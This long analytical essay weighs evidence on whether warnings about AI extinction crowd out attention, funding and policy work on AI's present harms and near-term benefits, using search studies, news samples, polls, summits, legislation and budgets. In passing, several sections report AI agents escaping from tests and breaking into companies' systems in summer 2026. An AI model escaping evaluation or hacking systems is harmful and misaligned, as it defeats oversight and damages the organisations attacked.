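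Other studies of the pandemic mostly agree. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about the climate. They even saw it as a bigger threat than the virus. Attention did fall, however. Web searches for "climate change" rose sharply after Greta Thunberg's speech at the United Nations in September 2019, but by the following summer searches on environmental issues had dropped steeply to new lows, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020).

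Some contrary evidence comes from a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, quoted in the blog post *The finite pool of worry* (2022). Tweets about climate change became less negative, and expressed less fear and anger, as COVID-19 cases and deaths increased. The researchers took this as support for finite worry, but a person can stay worried about the climate without tweeting about it. Surveys are better evidence, though their results vary too. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and mentions work in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

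Hoes and Gilardi's scales measure something close to worry rather than attention, which limits what their result can prove. If Sisco and colleagues are right, worry about present harms would persist even if extinction had crowded every other AI story out of the news. The experiments would then have produced much the same result whether or not the warnings draw attention away from other AI issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, makes a similar point. It accepts the experiments as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but treats the effect on funding, regulators and institutions' agendas as an open question.

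Attention behaves differently partly because so much of it passes through institutions with limited room. *The rise and fall of social problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988), the standard account, describes newspapers and other places of public debate as arenas, each with a "carrying capacity" that limits how many problems it can deal with at once. People promoting different problems compete for the space and need a steady supply of drama to keep it. Success in one arena helps in others, as when a newspaper campaign leads to a parliamentary hearing, which then gives the newspaper another story. A few problems reach what Geels and Penna, quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, call "celebrity status". Professionals and activists maintain some attention to a larger number, and most problems continue to get little.

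Extinction is well suited to this contest because few stories are more dramatic. The model also allows the definition of a problem to change over time, so "the AI problem" could shift from biased software to machines that escape control. People who work on bias might then lose their place in the debate even as public attention to AI grew. The model fits lost benefits less well. A tutoring program is not a social problem, and it can find buyers without wide public attention. But a public cause that AI could help remedy, such as long waits for cancer scans, might lose attention.

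As discussion of COVID-19 grew on Twitter and in the news, discussion of terrorism and climate change fell, but discussion of unemployment and the economy, which are more closely related to the pandemic, rose. AI's benefits and dangers are also related, since they come from the same technology and often involve the same companies and reporters, which is a reason to expect attention to both to rise together. But people discussed unemployment because the pandemic was causing it, whereas the risk of extinction doesn't cause AI's benefits, such as better diagnosis. The pandemic was also a much larger shock, closing schools and filling hospitals within weeks. Talk of extinction from AI has never dominated public life to that extent, so it probably draws much less attention away from other subjects.

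### What people searched for

At the end of 2023, the year existential risk became headline news, Grunewald published a study of whether critics of AI's present harms had lost out as a result. He looked at behaviour instead of opinions, using evidence from new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the history of environmentalism.

The US executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British safety summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as weak evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, because an international summit has good reason to choose global dangers. Well-known critics gained Twitter followers faster during the surge of alarm than before it. Their funders also kept supporting them. In August 2023 the Ford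 Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five. The comparison with environmentalism was largely inconclusive. Climate change may have drawn attention away from air pollution, which kills far more people today than most realise, but rich countries had largely dealt with their own air pollution before they turned to climate change.

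Grunewald analysed the searches most carefully, using a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. A simple comparison of before and after would mislead, because ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI. In the model, general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in, say, algorithmic bias, while interest in existential risk may also affect interest in bias directly. Grunewald held general interest in AI constant to try to isolate that direct effect. The analysis used Google data from January 2022 onwards for 14 search topics, made up of four subjects, five critics and five organisations.

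The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.44). Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and those for algorithmic bias by 0.2, although the interval for bias includes zero. These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from an average week to one with more searches than 62% of weeks.

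Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero for most of the topics, and named copyright as the one possible exception to the finding that interest in present harms had not fallen. Searches for "AI ethics" are a second exception, since they fell by 0.1 and that interval also lies wholly below zero. The two clear rises were for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender. One possible explanation is that journalists writing about extinction asked these critics for comment, and readers then looked them up. That would make the critics better known without doing much for the problems they work on.

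Searches for copyright and AI ethics both rose by at least one standard deviation between the period after ChatGPT's launch and the period after the surge of alarm. If the model is right, they would have risen slightly more without the alarm, so it displaced some interest in these subjects but hardly left them neglected.

Grunewald acknowledges that the model is certainly wrong in places, because it assumes that the hidden influences on each kind of interest are independent, when a single news event could easily drive several at once. "Copyright" also covers much more than AI, and some of the grants may have been settled before the alarm began. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and discloses being closer to the people who worry about existential risk, concludes only that five weak pieces of evidence together give some reason to think the warnings had not reduced attention to present harms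 by then. The larger gap for the argument about benefits is that none of the 14 topics was a benefit. An obvious next step would be to run the same model on searches for medical AI or AI tutors.

### What the news covers

A large sample of news articles can help show whether extinction dominates coverage of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the whole surge of 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to identify the negative effects mentioned in each article, and 16,312 articles mentioned at least one.

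Of those 16,312 articles, 7.24% mentioned existential risk. Half mentioned risks to society, chiefly economic ones such as job losses, and the use of AI to deceive people. About a third mentioned legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk a little more often (9.1%) than left-leaning ones (6.8%). Articles mentioning existential risk made up a little under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

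Allaham and colleagues counted only harms, but their figures also give a rough clue about benefits. Before looking for harms, the model picked out 32,439 articles that described any effect of AI on people or society, good or bad. About 16,000 of these described no harm. The model probably misclassified some of them, and nobody has checked what the rest are about, but most should describe an actual or possible benefit of AI. These 16,000 articles outnumber those that mention existential risk by about 14 to one.

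The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers could not include most of the articles they had identified because of paywalls and dead links. GPT-4o's labels for the kind of harm an article described also matched human readers' labels only moderately well, so the researchers kept only the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of cases. And the count gives equal weight to a front-page warning from a Nobel laureate and a passing sentence near the end of a business story, though readers may well remember only the warning.

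The choice of category also makes a large difference. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a broader category for unsafe and faulty AI, and 20% of the American articles about harm fell into it. The category covers both chatbots with weak safeguards and machines that wipe out humanity, so the 20% is a very poor estimate of the share of coverage devoted to extinction. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about the faulty chatbots, while right-leaning ones wrote more about dangerous capabilities and extinction.

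Neither study sorts good news into medicine, education and climate work. An average over nearly three years also can't show whether medical stories became rarer in a month such as June 2023, when the warnings were most prominent. To find out, researchers would have to count stories about AI in medicine each month and compare the totals with the number editors would normally have run.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) tracked hopes and fears about AI in thirty years of *New York Times* articles. Towards the end of the period, fear of losing control of AI increased, and so did hope for its use in healthcare. The hopes included systems that could help doctors make diagnoses, or check whether a patient with memory loss had remembered to drink. In at least one newspaper, then, growing fear of AI didn't reduce hope for its most popular benefit. However,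 the study ended years before ChatGPT, when both kinds of story were much rarer.

Even people who care a great deal about extinction also discuss other AI risks. *From paperclips to bombs* analyses posts on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early argument about existential risk. After ChatGPT came out, discussion there moved towards more tangible risks. The forum didn't split into camps, and most authors wrote about both existential and tangible risks. If concern about extinction tended to crowd out other subjects, one would expect to see that first on a forum like this.

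### What people fear and hope for

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

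People judged each priority separately, so they could support human control without giving up any innovation. The gap between eight in ten and five in ten therefore doesn't show that fear has pushed hope aside. Support for innovation is also a poor measure of how much people want AI's benefits. Someone might badly want a better diabetes treatment and still think that technology companies need no encouragement from Washington. Neither account of the poll reports a question about medicine, schools or anything else that people might hope to get from AI.

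To compare hopes with fears, a pollster would need to ask about each. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, uses separate sets of questions for benefits and risks because they "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". The benefit questions include whether AI will bring strong economic growth and help humanity deal with existential threats. The risk questions include whether AI will itself become such a threat. Someone could reasonably say yes to both. The 2023 Ipsos poll suggests that many people would, since majorities saw more benefits than drawbacks and also felt nervous.

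The AP-NORC poll also doesn't show that warnings of extinction made people wary. The interviews took place after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked companies, and after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, so the fear of losing control was based on more than speculation. But about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, so he might want AI to slow down even if he had never heard warnings of extinction.

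## Evidence from laws, summits and budgets

Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, and in principle it could do that without neglecting hospitals or schools. A critic who says that governments have neglected them as a result needs to show that programmes for useful AI stalled when officials were paying more attention to catastrophe, and that the two kinds of work competed for something scarce, such as staff, money or legislative time. The critic also needs to rule out a third cause, such as an election, that could explain both the stalled programmes and the greater attention to catastrophe.

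For example, attention to existential risk would displace a near-term benefit if a health ministry shelved a plan to share hospital scans with software developers because its only two AI experts had left to draft a law on frontier models. If a new finance minister had also cut the ministry's budget that month, the plan might have been shelved anyway. Few cases are as clear as the first, partly because nobody announces the programmes they never started. But governments do publish orders, declarations and budgets, which show what they did when warnings about existential risk were most prominent.

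### The American order of 2023

President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed officials to study how AI could increase biological risks, encourage companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders, and check whether federal data could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

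The same order listed many tasks for promoting useful AI. The health department had to favour grants for tools that profile a patient's immune responses, and to write a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. Within a year, the Department of Veterans Affairs had to hold two national competitions for AI that improves veterans' care, and the education department had to produce guidance on AI, including a toolkit for school leaders. The energy department had 180 days to report on how AI could improve the electricity grid, and also had to support AI tools for tackling climate change. The order also called for at least four new national AI research institutes, on top of the existing 25.

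An order can ask for more than officials have time to do, so it matters whether they did the work. The health department had up to 90 days to set up a task force, which then had a year to write a plan for using AI in health care. The plan was therefore due by late January 2025. The department published it on 10 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. It met the deadline even though the order also gave it a part in the work on biological risks. It might have written a better plan with fewer other duties, but nothing suggests that the plan stalled.

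The order offered little new federal money for beneficial uses of AI, such as in hospitals, and no more for safety. Much of it directed agencies to give priority to AI within existing grant programmes, and one of the few sums it mentions is up to $2 million in prizes for organisations that help small businesses with AI.

Ten days after the health plan appeared, President Trump took office and rescinded the order, ending its instructions on medicine, schools and climate along with those on dangerous models. If work on catastrophic risk displaced useful AI, we would expect useful AI to gain when a government drops that work. The change of president is also an obvious third factor that could explain both changes. Trump opposed much of Biden's climate policy, so if federal work on AI for the climate shrank in 2025, fear of extinction is an unlikely reason.

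### From Bletchley to Delhi

Competition for space is easiest to see at summits, which last a few days and end in a declaration of a page or two. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which mentions health, education, clean energy and climate well before it warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But both items on its agenda for joint work concern risk. The countries would build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers of frontier AI and develop policies to deal with them. The lack of a similar agenda for AI's benefits is about the best evidence from any summit that attention to risk displaces attention to benefits.

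The British government, which hosted the summit, announced funding for useful AI when official alarm about existential risk was at its peak. This weakens the argument that attention to that risk holds back near-term benefits, at least in Britain. On 26 October, a week before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned in a speech that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. In the same speech he announced £100 million for using AI to find treatments for previously incurable diseases. A few days later his government promised up to £2 million for AI tools to help teachers plan lessons.

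The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept safety on the agenda and added other topics. In *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, the British government promised talks on innovation and on sharing AI's benefits equally. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry. The declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, calls for cooperation on "safety, innovation and inclusivity" and supports practical uses of AI for the United Nations' development goals.

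By the Paris summit in February 2025, safety had become one concern among several. Business Standard (2025) reported that the final statement's priorities included wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability, with "safe" listed between "ethical" and "secure". Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries, not including the United States or Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, had already complained that a draft printed in Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) said "absolutely nothing" about the dangers of superintelligent AI.

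A year later, the word "risk" no longer appeared in the summit declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has seven themes, among them skills, science, economic growth and energy efficiency. Even the passage on security presents secure AI as necessary to maximise the benefits. The declaration has 88 endorsers, including the United States, Britain and China.

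This change has at least two possible explanations. Benefits may have gained room on the agenda because risks were given less, as the displacement argument predicts. Or the hosts may have chosen subjects that suited them. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with widening the agenda to economic growth and social inclusion, which are natural priorities for the first host from the developing world. American interests had changed too. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a delegation that came to promote American technology and rejected global governance of AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the declaration fitted the Trump administration's views well.

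The hosts' choices explain the timing better. Public warnings did not decline between the Paris and Delhi summits, a period in which the Statement on Superintelligence came out and models became much more capable. If public alarm pushed benefits off governments' agendas, the Delhi summit should have covered them less than Bletchley did.

A place in a declaration probably isn't worth much either. Nearly every initiative in the Delhi text is voluntary, and the countries merely "take note" of most of them. They did not promise to buy any scanners or train a set number of teachers. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put a "$200 billion boost" in the headline. That investment would matter far more than the wording, but investors may have planned much of it anyway. If a summit devoted to benefits directly delivers so few of them, a summit devoted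 to safety can't have deprived patients or pupils of much.

### National plans in 2025

In January 2025 the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations on matters such as computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. Its author was Matt Clifford, an investor who had been one of Sunak's two representatives in the preparations for Bletchley, so the same person worked on both subjects. He couldn't write a plan for hospitals while he was negotiating with other countries about frontier risk, so the summit may have delayed that work. It may also have helped, since Clifford came to the plan knowing the companies and officials involved. In any case, Britain had a new government by then, which had promised economic growth and wanted its own plan.

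A month later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. People who worry about neglected harms have a fair complaint, because a public body set aside bias, a present harm, to concentrate on graver ones. But the institute had never been responsible for getting AI into clinics, so the decision did not delay better diagnosis for patients.

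The United States followed a similar course. In April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI in schools that created a task force, a national competition for pupils and a teacher training programme. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than 90 federal actions. It proposed places where companies could test AI under looser rules, and efforts to speed its use in fields such as health care. Although the administration had little patience for talk of extinction, the plan also called for some of the work that such talk had encouraged, including research into how AI models work and how to control them, and tests of whether frontier models threaten national security.

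In 2025, official interest in existential risk fell and plans for useful AI multiplied, which fits the displacement argument. But both countries had changed governments, which could also explain the shift, and both had launched programmes for useful AI in 2023, when interest in the risk was high.

### What state legislators worked on

State legislatures have short sessions, in some states only a few months every two years, so bills compete heavily for time. In 2025, legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills, and 38 states adopted around 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

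Health care had a large share of the bills. The law firm Manatt counted more than 250 bills that year on AI in health care, of which 33 became law. Only California and New York passed major laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. If bills are a fair measure of legislators' attention, talk of extinction had not stopped state legislators from working on AI in health care.

The health bills are less encouraging than they first appear for patients who want more AI, because many would restrict it. Some, for instance, would stop insurers from refusing treatment based on an algorithm's output, or limit chatbots that act as therapists. Such laws may be wise, but they respond to present harms, so talking less about extinction wouldn't remove them.

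Counting bills also gives a one-page bill that sets up a study group the same weight as a law that takes months to negotiate. California's long fight over frontier models probably took more of its legislators' time than several health bills combined. Records of hearings and staff hours would better measure the competition for legislators' time.

### After the summer of 2026

When AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, official attention to catastrophic risk rose again, this time because of real events. This is the best recent chance to see whether work on AI's benefits stalls when that attention rises.

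The G20 continued its work on AI's benefits. G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) reproduces an agreement dated 2 September that opens with productivity, scientific progress and small businesses. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump that morning launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to guide people to federal services, and promised not to "stifle" the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that he backed the rapid building of data centres despite local opposition.

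A president announcing several things in one day doesn't prove that every agency had enough staff for all of them. But the Accord requires very little of the government. The companies are to police themselves with the help of outside evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that they have until 31 December to hire external auditors. The auditors will cost the companies money, but none of it comes from a public health programme.

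Congress could make larger demands. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
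| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The sponsors present safety and benefits as compatible. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, writes of both an "existential threat to humankind" and a "great opportunity for scientific advancement". In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors hopes it will lead to "an age of responsible AI innovation". Politicians say such things about most bills, so the bills' scope is better evidence. When Republicans and Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, a sponsor said it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan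 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A small firm that makes software for reading X-rays would not have to file anything.

The House has too little time for all its AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. A bill on frontier AI could therefore take floor time that a bill on medical data needed, but at that point the frontier bills were still waiting too. The House had just found time for a bill on the electricity costs of data centres, so it put household energy costs ahead of both extinction risk and better diagnosis.

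Staffing could become a bigger problem than floor time. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators who understand frontier models well enough to test them inside the companies that build them. These experts are rare and expensive, and the Food and Drug Administration also needs AI experts to review medical devices. If the new regulator hired them away and device reviews slowed, safety work would displace a benefit to patients. Congress could prevent this by paying for more experts at both agencies. None of the bills has passed, so this is still only a possibility.

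Some groups that work mainly on present harms have joined the campaign for such laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter urging the Senate to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute. The letter lists extra protections for children who use chatbots among the measures that deserve attention beyond its minimum demands. This is a small sign that one danger took precedence over another, but the groups that care most about children accepted it, and none of the measures on that list would have promoted useful AI.

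Events in the European Union are harder to interpret. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. These uses include software that marks exams, screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. But the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Someone worried about present harms could argue that the EU gave priority to frontier AI and delayed protections for job applicants and pupils.

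This sequence doesn't support the benefits claim. Companies that sell AI to hospitals and schools got more time to comply, so if anything the postponement should speed adoption. The EU postponed the rules because companies had complained about their cost and the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late, and neither reason has to do with extinction. The same package banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, so the EU was still addressing present harms.

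### Public and private money

Few governments report spending on "catastrophic risk" and "useful AI" separately, but some individual sums can be compared. The table shows a few of them.

| Purpose | Who pays | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute (2023) | British government | £100 million at first |
| AI for diseases so far incurable (2023) | British government | £100 million |
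| AI Safety Institute (2024) | US Congress | About $10 million for a year |
| Three research institutes on AI for education and climate (2023) | US government and partners | About $60 million over five years |

Britain initially gave the two purposes equal sums. American funding came to about $10 million a year for safety and $12 million a year for the three institutes, which were only a small part of federal spending on useful AI. Government research into catastrophic risk is therefore large enough for a trade-off to be conceivable. The £100 million for the taskforce could have doubled the fund for incurable diseases, but the Treasury might instead have spent it on something else, such as roads, or not spent it at all.

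The National Science Foundation announced the American institutes in May 2023, the same month as the statement on extinction. Two were for education, including help for children with speech and language difficulties, and one was for farming and forestry in a changing climate. Officials had chosen them before the statement came out, so they don't show how funders react to alarm, though the alarm didn't stop them from going ahead.

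Private investment in AI is far larger than charitable funding for AI safety. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in one round of fundraising in September 2026. That is 750 times the amount that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, offered for technical safety research in February 2025, which was about $40 million. Companies also fund safety research, but even several times Open Philanthropy's offer would be a tiny fraction of what investors put into AI. Money for safety can't be the main reason that a profitable medical product goes without investment. It could matter more for products that investors avoid, such as a tutor for children whose parents can't pay.

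### Donors with fixed budgets

A trade-off is most likely in philanthropy. A government can borrow and a company can raise more capital, but a foundation that has set its budget for the year must turn down one applicant to fund another.

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It funds work on AI risk, pandemics, farm animals and global health. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that malaria prevention charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, the $40 million for technical safety research could have saved about 8,000 people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save the same number on average. A donor who cares only about people alive today should prefer the safety research if it lowers the risk by more than that, but nobody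 can measure whether it does.

This is a real loss to some of the poorest people in the world. But a child who dies of malaria for lack of a bed net has not lost a benefit of AI. The money would have held back AI's benefits only if it had been taken from something like medical AI, and there is little sign that it was. The foundation has also funded that kind of work. It gave about $11 million for work on a universal flu vaccine and better protein-design software to the laboratory of David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins by computer. In 2025 it also started a $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress.

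Other donors fund AI's near-term benefits. In 2024 the Bezos Earth Fund offered up to $100 million for uses of AI that help the climate and nature, two and a half times what Open Philanthropy offered technical safety researchers the next year. A scientist who wants to predict crop failures with AI is more likely to get a grant there than from a foundation focused on extinction risk, and would gain nothing if that foundation stopped funding safety work.

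People are harder to replace than money. The career adviser 80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a typical working life, a total that is nearly fixed. It was founded to help people find work that does the most good, and for years it recommended a range of causes. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the world cope with the arrival of very powerful AI, which meant less new advice on other problems. Open Philanthropy has been its largest funder, so one foundation's priorities can influence both where grants go and which jobs talented graduates consider.

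The displacement argument is most plausible for career advice that steers people into AI safety. A machine-learning graduate who joins a safety team can't spend the same years building software that finds tumours, and good candidates for both jobs are scarce. Concern about existential risk is the direct reason for the advice, so no third cause is needed to explain the link. But it is unknown how many of these people would otherwise have worked on medicine, education or climate. Some would have gone to a hedge fund, or to OpenAI to make frontier models more capable. The adviser could find out fairly easily by asking everyone who changes career after a consultation which job they turned down.

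## Whether fear of catastrophe slows the use of AI in medicine, education and climate work

Even with plenty of money and staff, the makers of software that finds tumours could fail because doctors or patients are too frightened of AI to try it. The most prominent person to complain of this kind of deterrence in 2026 is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run much of the world's AI.

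### Huang's complaint

In July Huang told Axios (2026) that overreacting to "science fiction" about AI could slow adoption and cause America to lose its competitive edge. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026) adds that he thought the United States could lose its lead by using AI too little rather than too much.

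Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in September. He told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and said that other AI leaders who spread such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). In a podcast interview, he called existential fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*) and said doom talk could scare young people out of going to college (Scribner, 2026, *"Enough predictions": Jensen Huang unloads on AI doomsday fears*). In early October, the press reported that he had raised his objections with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over lunch at the White House on 29 September.

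Huang gives no measurements of the harm he alleges, and much of it would come from fear of unemployment rather than fear of extinction. A teenager who skips college because AI may take every job would still be afraid if nobody ever mentioned extinction. Huang tends to attack predictions of mass unemployment and extinction together, so it is hard to tell which he thinks causes the harm.

Radiology is a good test of Huang's argument because a frightening prediction about it reached medical students, who might have acted on it. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would soon do better. In a survey of 484 British medical students by Sit and colleagues (2020), 49% said AI made them less likely to choose radiology. Huang now cites the prediction as a failure and says the world needs more radiologists than ever, according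 to 龙's Chinese-language article *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”* (2026). If the students acted on their fears, patients may well be waiting longer for scans today. But the students were worried that AI would do the job well, which is different from fearing a catastrophe.

In the same article, Huang lists as false the prediction that AI would write 90% of code within a year. That prediction looks more late than wrong, since Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

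Nvidia sells more chips when more people use AI. After an earlier complaint of this kind from Huang, Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* noted that the boom had added nearly $100 billion to his fortune. Nvidia's incentive isn't entirely one-sided, because defending against rogue AI agents would also take more chips, as Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. The companies that issue warnings also have interests, and critics cited by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI could use safety rules to entrench their position. We can't infer from either side's motives whether frightened people use less AI.

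Amodei replied at the lunch that it was important to be honest, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Stan (2026) retold, without having verified it, in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*. In June he had already rejected the charge that his warnings were marketing, saying that he discussed remedies in every interview, though he was talking mainly about jobs (The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026)). Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, disputes Huang's estimate of zero risk, observing that the AI laboratories themselves don't claim this and that Huang had recently advised any company that felt out of control to pause or pace its work. Hinton, whose estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of societal collapse had annoyed Huang, admits that such figures are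 a "wild guess". This supports Huang's complaint that they aren't science, though his own figure of zero is also a guess.

None of these replies addresses deterrence. Amodei could be honest and right about the danger, and still put people off useful software. Huang himself gave the best answer on 28 September, when Nvidia launched a platform for keeping AI agents within their limits. He said in the press release that AI's potential "will only be realized if we solve AI safety". If he is right, at least some of the concern he deplores helps to sell AI.

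### Doctors and patients

The American Medical Association found that 66% of American physicians used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% in 2023. Much of this use was for paperwork, such as visit notes and discharge instructions. The increase came in the period when warnings that AI could cause human extinction first became front-page news. Use might have grown faster without those warnings, but if they were a powerful deterrent, figures like these should show some effect.

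British family doctors have been slower to adopt AI. In a survey of 2,108 of them, published by the Nuffield Trust in December 2025, 28% said they used AI at work. Large majorities of both users and non-users worried about being sued, clinical errors and patients' privacy. American doctors have similar concerns. When the American Medical Association asked them which regulatory step would most increase their trust in AI tools, 47% ranked increased oversight first. Stricter rules might speed up adoption among these doctors, the opposite of what Huang expects.

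Hospitals can be slow to adopt AI even when the people in charge want it. In 2023 the National Health Service in England began a £21 million programme to bring AI that helps read chest scans to 66 hospital trusts. Researchers led by a team at University College London found that contracts took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, a year and a half after all the contracts were due, a third of the trusts still weren't using the tools on patients. The researchers blamed overworked staff, old and incompatible computer systems, and lengthy approval procedures. They also found scepticism and poor understanding of AI among staff. Alarming headlines could have added to the scepticism, but they didn't cause the computer problems.

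Patients are warier than doctors. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Most thought it would damage the relationship between patient and doctor, and 37% thought it would make medical records less secure.

Extinction doesn't appear among the main reasons in any of these surveys. But researchers usually give people a list of reasons to choose from, so the surveys may have missed this fear. Open-ended questions are a better check. In late 2021, Pew asked Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words. The most common answers were job losses (19%) and surveillance and privacy (16%), while 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people. A small minority therefore had this fear before ChatGPT and before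 most of the public warnings. However, Pew was asking about AI in general, and someone who fears superintelligence may still be happy for software to check a mammogram.

### Schools and universities

By 2025, 54% of American students and 53% of teachers of English, mathematics and science were using AI for school, according to the research organisation RAND. Both figures had risen by more than 15 percentage points within two years. Among British undergraduates, use rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025, according to the Higher Education Policy Institute. Fear of catastrophe is unlikely to explain why many of the remaining 8% did not use AI.

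The British students said the main things that put them off were the risks of being accused of cheating (53%) and of getting false results (51%). In RAND's survey, half of American students worried about being falsely accused, and 61% of parents thought that more AI in schoolwork would harm critical thinking. Principals had more practical problems. When RAND asked them in 2024 what had influenced their use of AI, about seven in ten mentioned a lack of training, and as many mentioned data privacy and not knowing what to use it for.

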